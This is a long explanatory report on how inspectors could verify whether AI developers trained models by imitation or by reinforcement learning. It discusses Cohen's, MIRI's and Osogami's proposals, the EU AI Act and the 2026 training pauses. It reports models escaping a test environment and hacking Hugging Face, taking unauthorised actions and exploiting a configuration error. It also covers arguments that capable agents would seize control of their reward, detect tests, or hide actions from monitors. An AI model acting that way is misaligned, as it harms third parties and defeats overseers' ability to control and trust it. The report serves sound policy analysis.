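# Verifying how an AI model was trained: agreements that restrict methods rather than compute

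## Imitation, reinforcement learning and the question a verifier must answer

Verifying AI training methods means establishing, from outside a company, how it trained a model. The problem arises under agreements that limit methods instead of computing power. Such an agreement might let developers train models to imitate human work but forbid large-scale reinforcement learning (RL), a form of trial and error. The usual motive is a fear that RL, unlike imitation, produces systems that pursue goals against human wishes. No such agreement is in force, and no inspectorate exists to police one. Whether inspectors could verify compliance depends on what the methods are and what traces they leave.

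### How training changes a model

A language model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very long list of numbers, called its weights. The K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence published an unusually full account of its work in *K2-Horizon* (2026). Its flagship model has about 379 billion weights, stored in a 758-gigabyte file. A training program starts from arbitrary values and repeatedly adjusts them to improve the model's output by some measure. Developers save copies of the weights during training, known as checkpoints. Verification is difficult mainly because the finished file contains no record of how the weights were produced.

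Pretraining comes first and uses the most computation. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. The K2 Team pretrained its flagship model on 15.1 trillion tokens. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any text plausibly but is an unreliable assistant.

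Pretraining data now includes synthetic text as well as the human writing that textbook accounts describe. The K2 Team generated roughly 10 trillion tokens of synthetic text for pretraining, so a rule that allowed "imitation of human data" would be hard to apply even at this first stage.

All training after pretraining is called post-training. One part of it, supervised fine-tuning, keeps the same objective as pretraining but uses prompts paired with good responses. *LLMs and Agentic AI Systems for Smart Grids* (2026), a tutorial on language models for power grids, defines the method as reducing the token-by-token difference between the response the model predicts and the one in the example. Pretraining and supervised fine-tuning are both imitation, in the sense that the model learns to reproduce text that someone or something supplies.

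The examples a model imitates often come from another model. In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher". For example, Arcee fine-tuned its Trinity Large model partly on instructions written by stronger teacher models, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) distinguishes distillation from imitation because an imitator sees only the action an expert chose, while a student in distillation sees the probability the teacher gave to every possible action. An inspector can treat both as imitation, but should still ask how the teacher got its skills.

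In RL, by contrast, the model produces a complete attempt at a task, called a rollout. Something scores the attempt, and the training program then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The loop repeats with the adjusted model.

The source of the score matters a great deal. In RL from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict those preferences and score new answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 mentions crowd workers whose tasks include this sort of "preference selection". In RL on checkable outcomes, a computer assigns the score by checking, for example, whether a program passed its tests or a final number matched the answer key. A developer can score millions of attempts this way without a person reading any of them, and the score has no built-in tendency to favour what a human would have done. At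 large scale this is experiential RL, the natural target of a rule on methods. Real pipelines also include intermediate cases. The K2 Team used another language model to judge many mathematics and science answers.

### One programming task, two methods

Take a small job: write a function that merges overlapping bookings in a calendar.

To teach this by imitation, a developer has an engineer write a solution. The training program goes through the solution token by token, making the model more likely to produce each token. The code never has to run, and if it has a bug, the model learns the bug too.

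To teach the same task by RL, a developer needs no solution at all, only a set of tests. The model generates 16 attempts, the number that the K2 Team used in RL for its reasoning expert, whose tasks included coding. A computer runs each attempt against the tests and gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Suppose 4 of the 16 pass. The K2 Team's formula turns each score into an "advantage" by comparing it with the rest of the group:

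advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

The average here is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each passing attempt gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. The training program makes the tokens of passing attempts more likely and those of failing attempts less likely, in proportion to these advantages. If only one attempt had passed, its advantage would have been close to 4, so a rare success has a larger effect than a common one. If all 16 attempts pass or all fail, their results don't differ, and the K2 Team discards the group. Each batch held 64 tasks, or 1,024 attempts.

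The winning code in this story came from the model itself, and it may look like nothing an engineer would write. It is fair to ask whether RL then teaches anything new or only makes a model do reliably what it could already do now and then. The K2 Team's data point to a bit of both. For an expert model trained on office work, the team generated 32 attempts per task and followed the results through training. The chance that a single attempt succeeded rose from 73.3% to 89.3%. The share of tasks that not one of the 32 attempts solved fell from 9.3% to 1.9%. Most of the gain was reliability, then, but some tasks went from out of reach to solvable. (This is one expert from one developer, with a language model doing the grading.)

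The two methods look far apart as stories and very close as mathematics. Leave out some averaging and a correction factor, and the quantities that the training program tries to make small are these:

imitation: −(sum of log-probabilities of the tokens in the example)

RL: −advantage × (sum of log-probabilities of the tokens in the attempt)

If the advantage is set to 1 and the engineer's code replaces the model's attempt, the second line becomes the first. The chips that update the weights do nearly the same arithmetic in both cases. The methods differ in who wrote the text and where the multiplier came from. RL also requires generating the attempts. The K2 Team used a separate group of machines for this, which ran alongside the trainer and received the new weights after every update.

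### Leading models use both

Developers use both imitation and RL, and the K2 Team's flagship shows how intertwined they are. After pretraining, the team continued next-token prediction for about 1.9 trillion more tokens on more selective material, including transcripts of software agents at work. It then used RL to train five separate experts from the same checkpoint, for search, knowledge work, tool use, scientific reasoning, and following instructions (including when to admit ignorance). The team merged the five sets of weights into one model, which takes a few minutes. It then returned to imitation, fine-tuning the merged model on demonstrations to repair its weak spots, so an inspector who saw only this last stage would miss the RL.

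Post-training took 13.3 days, of which 8.6 were fine-tuning and 4.7 were RL. But the five experts trained in parallel, and the 4.7 days cover only the longest path, so even with this much disclosure, the split of computation between fine-tuning and RL is hard to determine. Arcee used the same methods in different proportions. It devoted most of its cluster time to pretraining, followed by a post-training phase that its *Technical Report* calls "relatively light", with a short RL stage. All of this ran on the same cluster, whose chips were equally suited to imitation and RL.

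The largest companies disclose less. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that its reasoning models "are trained to reason through reinforcement learning", but gives no amounts. RL is clearly a big enough undertaking at OpenAI to have its own schedule. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it had paused RL for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and that its "largest planned frontier RL run" would stay on hold while it did smaller-scale training. Under an agreement, someone would have to check a company's claim that its chips were not being used for such a run.

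The balance between imitation and reinforcement learning (RL) has probably shifted as well. Michael K. Cohen, an AI safety researcher at UC Berkeley, called language models an "unholy hybrid" on the Center for AI Policy's podcast in September 2024. He said they were technically reinforcement learners, but weak ones that owed their strength to imitating human text. They are still hybrids, but "weak" fits less well now that OpenAI lists RL among the advances behind Astra.

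Verifiers therefore need to ask how much of each method a developer used and for what purpose. The purpose deserves as much attention as the amount, because teaching a model to say "I don't know" and teaching it to carry out long tasks on its own can both involve RL, and an agreement might well allow one and forbid the other. Verifiers also cannot count on finding separate training stages to inspect, since *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) proposes one procedure for both fixed and model-generated data.

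### Checking an amount and checking an activity

In work on verification, the prover is the party whose training is in question, usually a company or the state responsible for it, and the verifier is the party that checks. RL engineers also use "verifier" for the program that scores a rollout, which is unrelated to inspection. An honest prover wants to show that it followed the rule without handing over its weights, code or data, but the verifier has to plan for a dishonest one.

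A verifier can check how much computation took place or what the computation did. The amount is normally measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a chip. Cohen called FLOP a crude indicator of danger, but it has advantages for verification. Chips are physical objects with a known top speed, so a verifier who knows how many there are and how long they ran can calculate the most computation they could have done, without understanding the training.

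A rule on methods lacks that convenience. Astra was trained on more than 100,000 GPUs, the chips that do most AI work, OpenAI's Aidan Clark said, according to Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet*. That number is compatible with almost any mixture of imitation and RL.

Existing disclosure rules have the same gap. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), a disclosure under the EU's AI Act, reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text, describes the sources, and names GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 among the models that generated synthetic data. The form has no field for how OpenAI trained on this data. It also lets providers leave "dynamic datasets" out of the size estimate, a term that seems to cover rollouts because they are generated only during training. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for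 Claude Opus 5 mentions prompts and preference data from RL, but includes them in one total with web prose and software code.

A small RL run can improve a model while adding too little computation to show up in a check on the total. By the K2 Team's figures, its tool-use expert went through about 100 training steps of 2,048 attempts each, and an attempt averaged perhaps 14,500 tokens. That comes to around 3 billion tokens, against 15.1 trillion in pretraining, or one part in 5,000. The run still raised the expert's average score on its tasks from 47.3% to 53.0%. A check on total computation that was accurate to within 1% would miss it. Tokens are only a rough stand-in for computation, and chips generate text less efficiently than they train on it, but the check would miss the run even if its share of computation were ten times larger. An RL run meant to transform a frontier model would be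 much larger and so easier to detect in the total, but the companies do not disclose how much larger.

Verifying a ban also requires showing that no forbidden training run took place. The verifier can examine any run the prover declares, but to rule out others it needs some knowledge of everything else the prover's chips were doing. That includes ordinary service to customers, which resembles generating rollouts.

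Cohen suggested treaties to carry limits on dangerous systems abroad, and said that the parties should "take the necessary steps to verify compliance". He did not go into what the steps would be. A verifier has six kinds of evidence to work with:

- Compute totals set a ceiling on all the training that a prover could have done, and the declared uses of the chips have to account for it.
- Records of a run, meaning its code, data, settings and checkpoints, allow a verifier to repeat parts of the run and compare the results.
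- Measurements at the chips, such as power use or signed hardware reports about the code they loaded, may indicate what sort of work was under way.
- The origin of the training data matters because a human, another model or the model in training may have written it, and the rule may treat each differently.
- The finished model may show signs of RL in its behaviour or its weights, particularly beside an earlier checkpoint.
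- People who worked on the training know what they ran, and some of them may be willing to tell an inspector.

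## Rules on training methods that have been proposed or adopted

The EU's AI Act requires developers to document their training methods but lets them choose which methods to use. Researchers have proposed stricter rules, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each voluntarily stopped some reinforcement learning.

### A ban on long-term planning agents

*Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) proposed that governments ban developers from building sufficiently capable "long-term planning agents" and strictly control the resources needed to build them. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the most senior researchers in AI, are co-authors.

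A long-term planning agent is an algorithm designed to produce plans and to prefer the plan it expects to best serve a given goal over a long period. This definition doesn't mention RL, but Cohen said on the Center for AI Policy's podcast that RL agents trained for long horizons are "the central example in current research".

The argument is that if people can withhold reward from a system built to maximise it, a capable enough system has an incentive to remove their control over the reward. Cohen's short version is that very advanced RL agents will probably be extremely good at maximising reward, and that truly maximising it requires eliminating anything that might interrupt the reward.

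The longer version, from an earlier paper by Cohen, depends on several assumptions. The agent must understand the world at least as well as people do, and must gather information when doing so is worthwhile. It must also be unable to rule out in advance that interfering with the process that delivers its reward could earn it a high reward, and trying this must not have large downsides for it. Finally, it must have some way to take control. Cohen thinks the assumption about interference fits RL agents much better than humans, many of whom would refuse a machine that simply fed them pleasant experiences.

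It is less clear whether the argument applies to real models. Training a model to score highly doesn't necessarily make it pursue the score as a goal, let alone seize control to protect it. Cohen argues that an agent comes closer to being a true reward maximiser as its RL algorithm gets better at exploring what brings reward. If so, the behaviour of today's models is weak evidence for or against the argument.

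Cohen and colleagues prefer a ban to safety testing because they doubt that tests would reveal that an agent is dangerous. A realistic test gives the agent an opportunity to escape, which is reckless. A simulated opportunity works only if the agent doesn't recognise the simulation, because an agent that does has every reason to behave well. Cohen warned that researchers could spend years showing that such tests work on the best agents of the day and learn nothing about agents that can recognise the tests.

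On the podcast, Cohen also suggested a "pass" for systems that are basically pure imitations of humans. He said that predicting what a person will write may take more ability than the person has, but the resulting text will advance a goal only about as well as the person could. He conceded that someone might retrain such a model toward another objective and bring out the extra ability. Because a later round of RL could cancel the exemption, an inspector would need to know a model's whole training history. The leading models of 2026 would not qualify.

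Cohen's argument also does not apply to all RL. He has proposed Boxed Myopic AI, in which an agent works with a person in a sealed room and maximizes only the reward it receives before the door opens. The agent has no incentive to change the outside world, because any effects there would come too late to affect its reward. A rule based on this reasoning would depend on how far ahead the training rewards results, which an inspector could learn only from the training code and the design of the tasks.

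Cohen described enforcement on the podcast only in outline. Legislators would write the definition into law, list capabilities that indicate an agent could escape control, and estimate the resources and training regime that such an agent requires. CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley centre where Cohen worked, assigns oversight of development to governments. Takayuki Osogami of IBM Research writes in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025) that training compute is the only specific criterion Cohen and colleagues offer for deciding when an agent is dangerously capable. A proposal to restrict a kind of system would therefore be verified as a limit on compute.

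### Article IV of the MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants a halt to the development of superintelligent AI, has worked out in much more detail how compliance would be checked. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a full draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not exist.

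Article IV first limits training by the amount of compute used. It prohibits training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training above 10^23 FLOP. The post-training limit is meant for models that predate the agreement. Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with publicly released weights, so the drafters saw no way to stop people using them and aimed to prevent large modifications instead. Runs between 10^22 FLOP and these limits need advance permission, while smaller runs need no approval.

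These thresholds are low by current standards. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of weights times the number of training tokens. Osogami uses it to estimate that Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta with 405 billion weights and 15 trillion training tokens, took about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, or 40 times the MIRI ceiling. Sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Any larger cluster would have to be in a declared facility.

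The ceilings treat all methods alike, since the draft's definition of a training run includes pretraining, fine-tuning, RL and self-play. Method comes in through the approval procedure for runs above 10^22 FLOP:

1. Before the run starts, the state responsible reports it to the coalition's technical body, with all the training code, all the training data and an estimate of the computation. Staff examine the data under supervision, and the body can refuse the run if it gets too little access.
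2. The technical body approves in advance a set of small changes that the developer may make along the way. The developer reports each change when it makes it.
3. Inspectors representing the United States and China, physically present at the facility, verify that the code uses only techniques on an approved list, the AI Technique Whitelist. Both countries' inspectors must approve in writing. Either side can withhold approval or demand modifications, and neither may remove data or storage devices.
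4. During the run, the technical body may monitor progress and request checkpoints, including the finished model. If it sees worrying capabilities or behaviour, it can order a pause.

The technical body maintains the whitelist, and the United States and China can each veto its decisions. The list could cover almost everything that shapes a model's weights, including the architecture, the RL algorithm and how a developer generates data. It does not cover prompting a finished model.

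Scher and colleagues want to stop research into better training methods, not to forbid RL itself. An unfamiliar technique in the submitted code would be evidence of such research, so an RL algorithm well known in 2025 could be on the list. Negotiators who did want to restrict RL could keep the procedure and change only the list, which makes Article IV the most useful model available for a rule on methods.

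The drafters have good reason to restrict training methods as well as compute. By the estimate they use, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of capability by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after about two years, a training run of 10^24 FLOP would achieve what had previously taken 10^25. A cap on computation alone would have to keep falling until it applied to ordinary consumer computers.

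The whitelist leaves room for disputes over interpretation. Developers adjust their methods constantly, and each time two rival governments would have to agree on whether the result was still the approved algorithm or a new one. Scher and colleagues defend numerical caps partly because they prevent disputes over how to interpret qualitative language, citing the 150-kiloton limit on underground nuclear tests that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to in 1974.

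A second difficulty, specific to RL, is that inspectors would have to approve a run before most of the text the model will learn from exists. The developer could submit the tasks, the scoring code and the starting checkpoint, but the model writes most of its training text during the run. Inspectors would need access to these rollouts later, and Article IV makes no separate provision for them. The procedure also covers only runs that a state declares, and detecting undeclared runs depends on accounting for the chips.

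### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act already requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep a technical file on how it developed the model. Under Article 53 and Annex XI, the file must cover the training methods and techniques, the main design choices and the reasons for them, and what the provider designed the model to optimise for. It must also describe the data and their sources, and state how much computation the training used.

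This file goes only to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, or to a national authority, and only on request. The summary of training content, by contrast, is public. The law presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP have "high-impact capabilities", so their developers have further duties to evaluate them and reduce their risks.

Providers of new models have had to keep the file since August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce the duty only on 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents and conduct its own evaluation of a model, with access to the source code if necessary. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for giving incorrect or misleading answers to a request.

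The Act helps verification mainly by requiring a formal declaration that the provider can be punished for falsifying. The provider must describe the training but does not have to keep the checkpoints and rollouts that would let someone test the description. A company could truthfully state that it used RL but give little idea of how much, or for what. The duties also apply to models on the EU market, so they largely don't cover experimental models that never leave the company.

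### The voluntary pauses of 2026

OpenAI's two-week training pause in August 2026 came closest to a working restriction on RL. It followed a July incident in which the company's models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and four other services, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI used the time to strengthen its training environments and extend its monitoring, Help Net Security reports. The company also wanted more evidence of alignment before starting its largest planned run.

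The scope of this pause was vague from the start. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company had paused "some frontier RL training", in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Slows Down AI Training After Cybersecurity Concerns Over New Model* (2026). An inspector would have wanted to know which runs were paused, on which chips, and what counted as "frontier".

OpenAI paused training again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access. It resumed RL training and internal use of its frontier models on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to a company statement quoted in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company announced the resumption on 23 October.

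After its Claude models took unauthorised actions during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic halted only its high-risk RL environments (the simulated settings in which a model practises tasks) for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed most RL work, but some high-risk environments were still waiting for a manual review or a better automatic monitor, according to the Russian news report *Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей* (2026).

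Later in the year, Anthropic had a longer delay that affected a different method, pretraining. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed that the company had moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the disclosure, in which the main reasons are better security for the model's weights and better alignment. Pretraining is imitation, so an agreement that restricted only RL would have allowed this run.

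None of these accounts cites outside confirmation that the pauses took place. The closest thing is a pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI risk. They found several vulnerabilities, and OpenAI told them it had patched all those that affected its production safeguards. But METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic also planned an independent review with METR in connection with its cybersecurity incidents.

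Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post about Anthropic's delay, points out that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Its author still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company also mentioned a delay in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. That inference is sensible, and it suggests that liability for specific written statements can provide some assurance without an inspector, although it can't reveal what the chips were doing during the delay.

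In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded third-party evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment, the news agency ANI reported. In October, Anthropic agreed to have METR evaluate its models and safety practices, according to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026).

Amodei now wants to make this compulsory. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese summary of his November essay, lists five principles for legislation. One would require frontier companies to give independent evaluators nearly the same access as an employee, so that they could check what the safety measures are and how they work in practice. The mandate covers safety measures, not training methods, although evaluators with that much access might well learn about both.

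Another of Amodei's principles resembles a rule on methods, because it depends on what the chips are used for. Companies would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version, with an exemption for safety and security research. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research and which as improving capabilities. A ban on RL with exemptions for approved purposes would face the same problem.

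### Regulating autonomy instead

Osogami also worries about long-term planning agents but would regulate them by how autonomously they act, regardless of how developers made them. Much of their ability comes from computation at the time of use, for example when a program searches through many possible plans and a language model proposes the steps. On this reasoning, a developer could build a capable planner around a model trained only by imitation, and a rule on training methods would not cover it.

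Under Osogami's scheme, a developer would submit a list of the actions an agent may take, the maximum number it may take before a human intervenes, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. A regulator would review these before deployment. If experience showed that all sequences of, say, 99 actions carried very low risk, the regulator could allow 100. The count might include only actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, and leave out the tokens a model generates while reasoning.

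This would let an inspector look at logs of actions instead of reconstructing a training run, but the logs have to be complete. The Straits Times reports that one of the vulnerabilities METR and Redwood found at OpenAI could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. Osogami suggests that agents could count their own actions and shut down at the limit, but he lists reliable shutdown as an open question and has no solution for separate agents that happen to combine their efforts. A review before deployment would also have come too late to stop the Hugging Face attack, which started inside a test environment.

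Cohen would presumably object that an agent may behave well for 99 steps because it knows that a human checks at the hundredth. Osogami himself notes that an agent might act harmlessly until a chosen date. Inferring good behavior at step 100 from the first 99 is therefore least reliable for the agents that worry both of them most. Scher and colleagues argue that governments need to act before anyone trains a dangerous system, because afterwards they would have to control its use as well as its training.

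Osogami could fairly reply that if search can turn a permitted model into a dangerous planner, controls on use will be needed anyway. The two approaches are compatible, and he regards limits on training compute as one part of a wider system. His argument is strongest against relying on training rules alone.

### Whether developers could give up RL

Another practical objection is that RL may now be too valuable to abandon. OpenAI uses it to train its models to reason, and even modest runs by the K2 Team produced measurable gains. Any company or country that gave it up would expect to fall behind rivals that kept using it.

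Amodei makes a broader version of this argument. In a passage quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, he wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes safe development is possible. He was not discussing RL in particular, but his point about competition also applies to it. In the passage StanislavKrym quotes, Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

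Scher and colleagues agree that restraint by one side would achieve little, because the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months if the United States paused alone. They take this as a reason for a treaty. They respond to concerns about lost benefits by saying that existing models would stay in use and that the technical body could make exceptions for areas such as medicine and self-driving vehicles. They accept that the agreement would forgo some useful capabilities, but consider even a 10% chance of human extinction far worse.

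Cohen would reply that his ban applies only to agents above a certain level of capability, and that governments should relax it once researchers know how to make such agents safe. His boxed design, which seals an agent off from the world, would preserve some uses of RL. But he admits that such an agent could not interact rapidly with the economy. Much of the commercial interest in RL is now in agents that interact with the economy in this way.

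The pauses of 2026 are weak evidence of who is right. They show that companies can stop some RL for days or weeks when they have a strong enough reason. Neither company has offered to give up large-scale RL for years, which would be a far greater sacrifice.

Amodei would rather have governments set safety standards that rise with a model's capabilities, with the power to halt training when a company doesn't meet them. That approach depends on tests that a capable model can't fool. If such tests exist, inspectors have much less need to know how a company trained its model. If Cohen is right that the tests will fail, a rule on methods has the advantage that it applies before there is a dangerous model to test. That advantage holds only if developers can't produce the same kind of agent by a method the rule allows.

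## Drawing the line between imitation and reinforcement learning

A ban on "reinforcement learning" by name would fail because developers can get much the same result from a procedure that most of them call supervised fine-tuning. When the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, the two methods are equivalent, at least for a single update.

### Why the two updates point the same way

Take one task, and let π(y) be the probability that the model produces the attempt y. The reward R(y) is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. The success rate p is then the total probability of all the successful attempts:

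p = Σ R(y) π(y)

RL tries to raise p. For this the training program needs the gradient of p, written ∇p, which is the direction in which a small change to the weights raises p fastest. Differentiating the sum gives Σ R(y) ∇π(y). By a standard identity, ∇π(y) = π(y) ∇log π(y), and a sum weighted by π(y) is an average over the attempts that the model generates. Writing E for that average:

∇p = E[R(y) ∇log π(y)]

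Failed attempts add nothing, because their reward is 0. Successful attempts are a fraction p of the total, so:

E[R(y) ∇log π(y)] = p · E[∇log π(y) | success]

The last factor averages ∇log π(y) over the successes alone. Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of the texts it trains on, so the RL gradient is the supervised gradient on the model's own successes, multiplied by the success rate p. Since p is positive, it changes the size of the step but not its direction. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves the same identity by starting with the imitation of successes and deriving the RL gradient divided by p.

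Suppose the model makes 1,000 attempts and 200 succeed. REINFORCE, a basic RL algorithm, adds up the gradients from the successes and divides by 1,000. Supervised fine-tuning on the same successes adds up the same gradients and divides by 200. The supervised update is five times as large and points in the same direction. If the RL developer makes the step size five times larger, the two procedures produce identical weights, and no test of the finished model could tell them apart.

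With several tasks, the match depends on how the developer weights them. Suppose a second task yields 900 successes in 1,000 attempts. Weighting all 1,100 successes equally still matches REINFORCE, but weighting the tasks equally does not, because the harder task then counts for more. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests equal weighting of tasks and reports better results than the usual RL algorithms in every setting tried. The change takes one line in a standard RL program. A method presented as an improvement to RL is therefore mathematically closer to ordinary supervised learning than the algorithms it replaces.

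*What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) extends the point to other algorithms. REINFORCE raises p itself, while fine-tuning on successes raises something close to log p. GRPO, a popular algorithm that scales scores within a group as the K2 Team's formula does, raises roughly the arcsine of √p. All three quantities increase with p, so they set the same goal for a single question, and Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer one over another.

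### Where the match ends

Most RL programs also penalise failures, as the K2 Team's formula does. In the example, subtracting the average score of 0.2 makes each success count for +0.8 and each failure for −0.2. The subtraction doesn't change the update's direction when averaged over fresh attempts, because ∇log π(y) averages to zero over the model's outputs. But in any single batch, the update now depends on the 800 failures as well as the 200 successes, so it no longer equals imitation of the 200.

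Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, measured how much learning from failures adds to imitating successes. They trained Qwen models on mathematics questions with checkable answers, using the same data for every method and generating new attempts throughout training. For a model with 32 billion weights, imitating successes alone raised the average score on six benchmarks from 29.6 to 52.8, while DAPO, a leading RL algorithm, raised it to 59.9. Imitation therefore produced about three-quarters of DAPO's gain, and it produced about 85% in a model with 7 billion weights. These results cover only mathematics and one family of models, and the share could well be lower for agents doing long tasks. Still, in these experiments, a rule that banned DAPO but allowed the imitation of successes would have prevented at most about a quarter of DAPO's gain.

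The match also weakens as the samples become outdated. After one update the model has changed, but the 200 successes still come from the old version. An RL developer generates new attempts, whereas a supervised developer usually keeps training on the old ones. Russo shows that only the first step is a true RL step. Later steps move the model toward a fixed target, which is how the old model behaved when it succeeded.

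That target may be very close to the starting point. In Russo's example, a model chooses evenly between one option that works 49.5% of the time and another that works 50.5% of the time. Perfect imitation of its successes raises the overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%, which is 1% of the possible gain. But if the process is repeated, each round multiplies the odds of choosing the better option by 0.505/0.495, so after about 230 rounds the model would choose it 99% of the time. An inspector should therefore care how many times the developer went back to the model for new attempts.

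Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that penalising old failures eventually ruins a model, because the training program can always improve its objective by pushing their probability closer to zero. Fresh samples avoid this because the model stops producing attempts that have become improbable, so the program no longer penalises them. Imitating successes is stable with both old and fresh samples.

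None of this gives a sharp legal boundary. Le Roux and colleagues note that RL in practice rarely uses perfectly fresh attempts, partly because developers generate them in parallel with training. Freshness is therefore a matter of degree, and so is the distance from supervised learning. In *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, Qin and Springenberg (2025) connect the two for stale data as well, showing that fine-tuning on filtered examples maximises a lower bound on the RL objective. The bound follows from the inequality x ≥ 1 + log x, where x is the new model's probability for an attempt divided by the old model's. It is exact when the two models are the same and loosens as they diverge. Qin and Springenberg tighten it by reweighting the examples and still call the result a form of supervised fine-tuning.

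### Rejection sampling and expert iteration

In rejection sampling, a developer has a model generate many attempts, keeps the ones that pass a check, and fine-tunes the model on those. Expert iteration repeats this with the improved model. STaR, a well-known version from 2022, fine-tunes a model on its own written reasoning whenever that reasoning led to a correct answer. ReST is similar but selects outputs by a score instead of by whether the answer is correct.

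Researchers disagree on what to call these methods. *Agent Q* (2024) groups them as "reinforced fine-tuning", while *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of AI research agents, classifies repeated training on a model's own output as supervised fine-tuning. The mathematics supports either name, because RL with a 0-or-1 reward is equivalent to alternating between filtering for successes and fitting the model to them, according to a theorem in *RL's Razor* (2025).

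*CUA-Master* (2026) describes a current example of this, a model that operates a computer. Its developers collect attempts that pass a check, fine-tune on them, and use the resulting model to collect attempts for the next round. To avoid drift, each round starts from the same base checkpoint and adds the new attempts to the old training set. This complicates inspection, because the last round is a single supervised run from a base model on a fixed dataset, and the earlier rounds are reflected only in the data. The developers then add conventional RL to get past a "capability plateau", so they evidently don't regard the two methods as interchangeable.

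*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy et al., 2026) gives one reason RL can retain an advantage over training on stored data. On many problems, checking an answer is easier than producing one, so a developer can train a fairly simple checker and then search only among models it scores highly, which takes less data. Rejection sampling with a good checker and frequent new attempts would share at least some of that advantage.

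### Preference optimisation on stored data

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one better and one worse. The training program raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one. It can do this entirely from stored data, without generating new answers during training or using a separate model to score them.

DPO isn't quite imitation either. Le Roux and colleagues observe that its objective can improve while the better answer becomes less likely, provided the worse answer's probability falls more. For an agreement, the source of the pairs matters more, because the same loss function can serve different kinds of training. If people wrote both answers and chose the politer one, DPO mildly adjusts the model's manner. If the model wrote both and a computer marked one as correct, DPO trains the model on scored outcomes. Chen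 and colleagues ran DPO repeatedly in this second way on their smaller model, which reached an average of 48.9, against 49.5 with GRPO.

### Reward-conditioned training

A developer can also keep every attempt and put a label in front of each. With the 1,000 attempts above, 200 would carry the label "success" and 800 "failure". The model learns from all of them by ordinary next-token prediction, and a user later prompts it with the "success" label. Decision Transformers, introduced in 2021, work this way, with numerical scores as the labels.

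Russo treats this as the same operation as filtering, because both are meant to produce the behaviour the model shows when it succeeds. But the developer discards nothing and uses the same loss as in pretraining, so a rule that forbade only filtering attempts would not cover it.

### RL objectives on human text

The opposite problem arises when an RL algorithm only imitates. Davis and Recht describe a program that samples from a model until the output exactly matches a given text, then updates the model on the match. Only one output counts as a success, so the average gradient over successes is ∇log π of that text, which is the ordinary supervised gradient. They note that this isn't practical, because a text with a probability of one in a million would take about a million tries. But it shows that a ban on RL algorithms can forbid a procedure that only trains a model to imitate human text.

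A more realistic variant is harder to classify. Suppose the model writes some reasoning before predicting the next passage of a human document, and gets a reward when the prediction is right. The human text serves as an answer key, and training reinforces reasoning that the model produced itself. At large scale this is experiential RL, even though humans wrote every document in the dataset.

### Distillation from a teacher trained with RL

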